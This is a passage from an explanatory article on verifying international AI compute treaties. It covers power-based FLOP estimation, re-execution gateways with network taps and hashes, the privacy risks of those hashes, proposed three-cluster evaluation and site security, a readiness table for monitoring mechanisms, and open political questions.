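The project is due to last 18 months and has published targets but no results so far. One target is to estimate computation from power with an error of at most 10%. Even if Lucid achieves this, a 10% error on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, which is above the European threshold. Lucid says that expanding from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

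Lucid Computing also reports Amodo's grades for the whole field. By Amodo's assessment, the algorithms for re-execution have advanced a lot, but work on securing the evaluation servers, checking that taps are properly installed and protecting sites is not on track. No one has started trying to break a complete re-execution system.

### The price compared with a chip count

A chip count reveals little more than the size and location of a data centre, but recording traffic requires the operator to keep customers' conversations for as long as the verifier may ask about them, even if it would otherwise have promised to delete them. The hashes can also reveal secrets. If each hash covered a single token in a standard packet, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and match each recorded hash to its token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted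 Processors* calculates that, in the worst case, one specialised chip could identify meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

The evaluation cluster is a bigger risk because the verifier's computers there process the operator's actual weights and data. Cankaya proposes three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result would be released only if all three agree. The clusters might fit into three racks, which guards could watch closely. The fast chips in them don't need to be trustworthy. A small trusted computer would give them the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed output, so a rigged chip couldn't repeat it.

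Installation is also more demanding than an inventory, which does not require anyone to stay after the chips are counted. The gateway records only what passes through it, and an extra cable, a radio transmitter or an employee with a portable drive could bypass it. Cankaya therefore proposes that cameras or guards continuously watch who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, and that sensors detect suspicious radio signals and sounds.

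Cankaya thinks negotiators will need such detailed evidence, because a verifier can learn little from a training run's total FLOP about whether an operator runs only approved models or avoids banned uses. That is right for those rules, but the full record contains far more than a verifier needs to check a rule that limits only FLOP. For such a rule, governments may prefer a cruder check that puts fewer secrets at risk.

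### How ready the methods are

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. "Near-term" means that engineers still have work to do but need no fundamental research, while "requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The monitoring methods received these ratings in April 2026:

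| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Identifying training from usage data | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates, near-term if it tries to evade |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |

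By these definitions, parts of the re-execution system are nearly ready. DiFR already works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 network taps to record trading data. But the complete system for use between two hostile governments has no working prototype, so it would belong under "requires R&D".

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Counters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Taps have an advantage because operators can add them to existing data centres. Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months, which looks optimistic because much of the security work is behind schedule.

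Political acceptance may take longer than the engineering. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Re-execution seems to need some of each: guards at the site, hashes that commit the operator to a record, and taps on the cables. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They also raise the question of how the two countries could do this research in a way both trust. That matters for the pilots, because neither government has much reason to rely on a device that only the other side's engineers have tried to break.

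Even a perfect gateway would cover only the data centres that have one. When Cankaya posted the proposal on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that it still needs trusted tracking of chips, because a government could build a data centre without the verifier knowing. Cankaya agreed, called this a very important problem that the proposal leaves aside, and expected the solution to be more political than technical.
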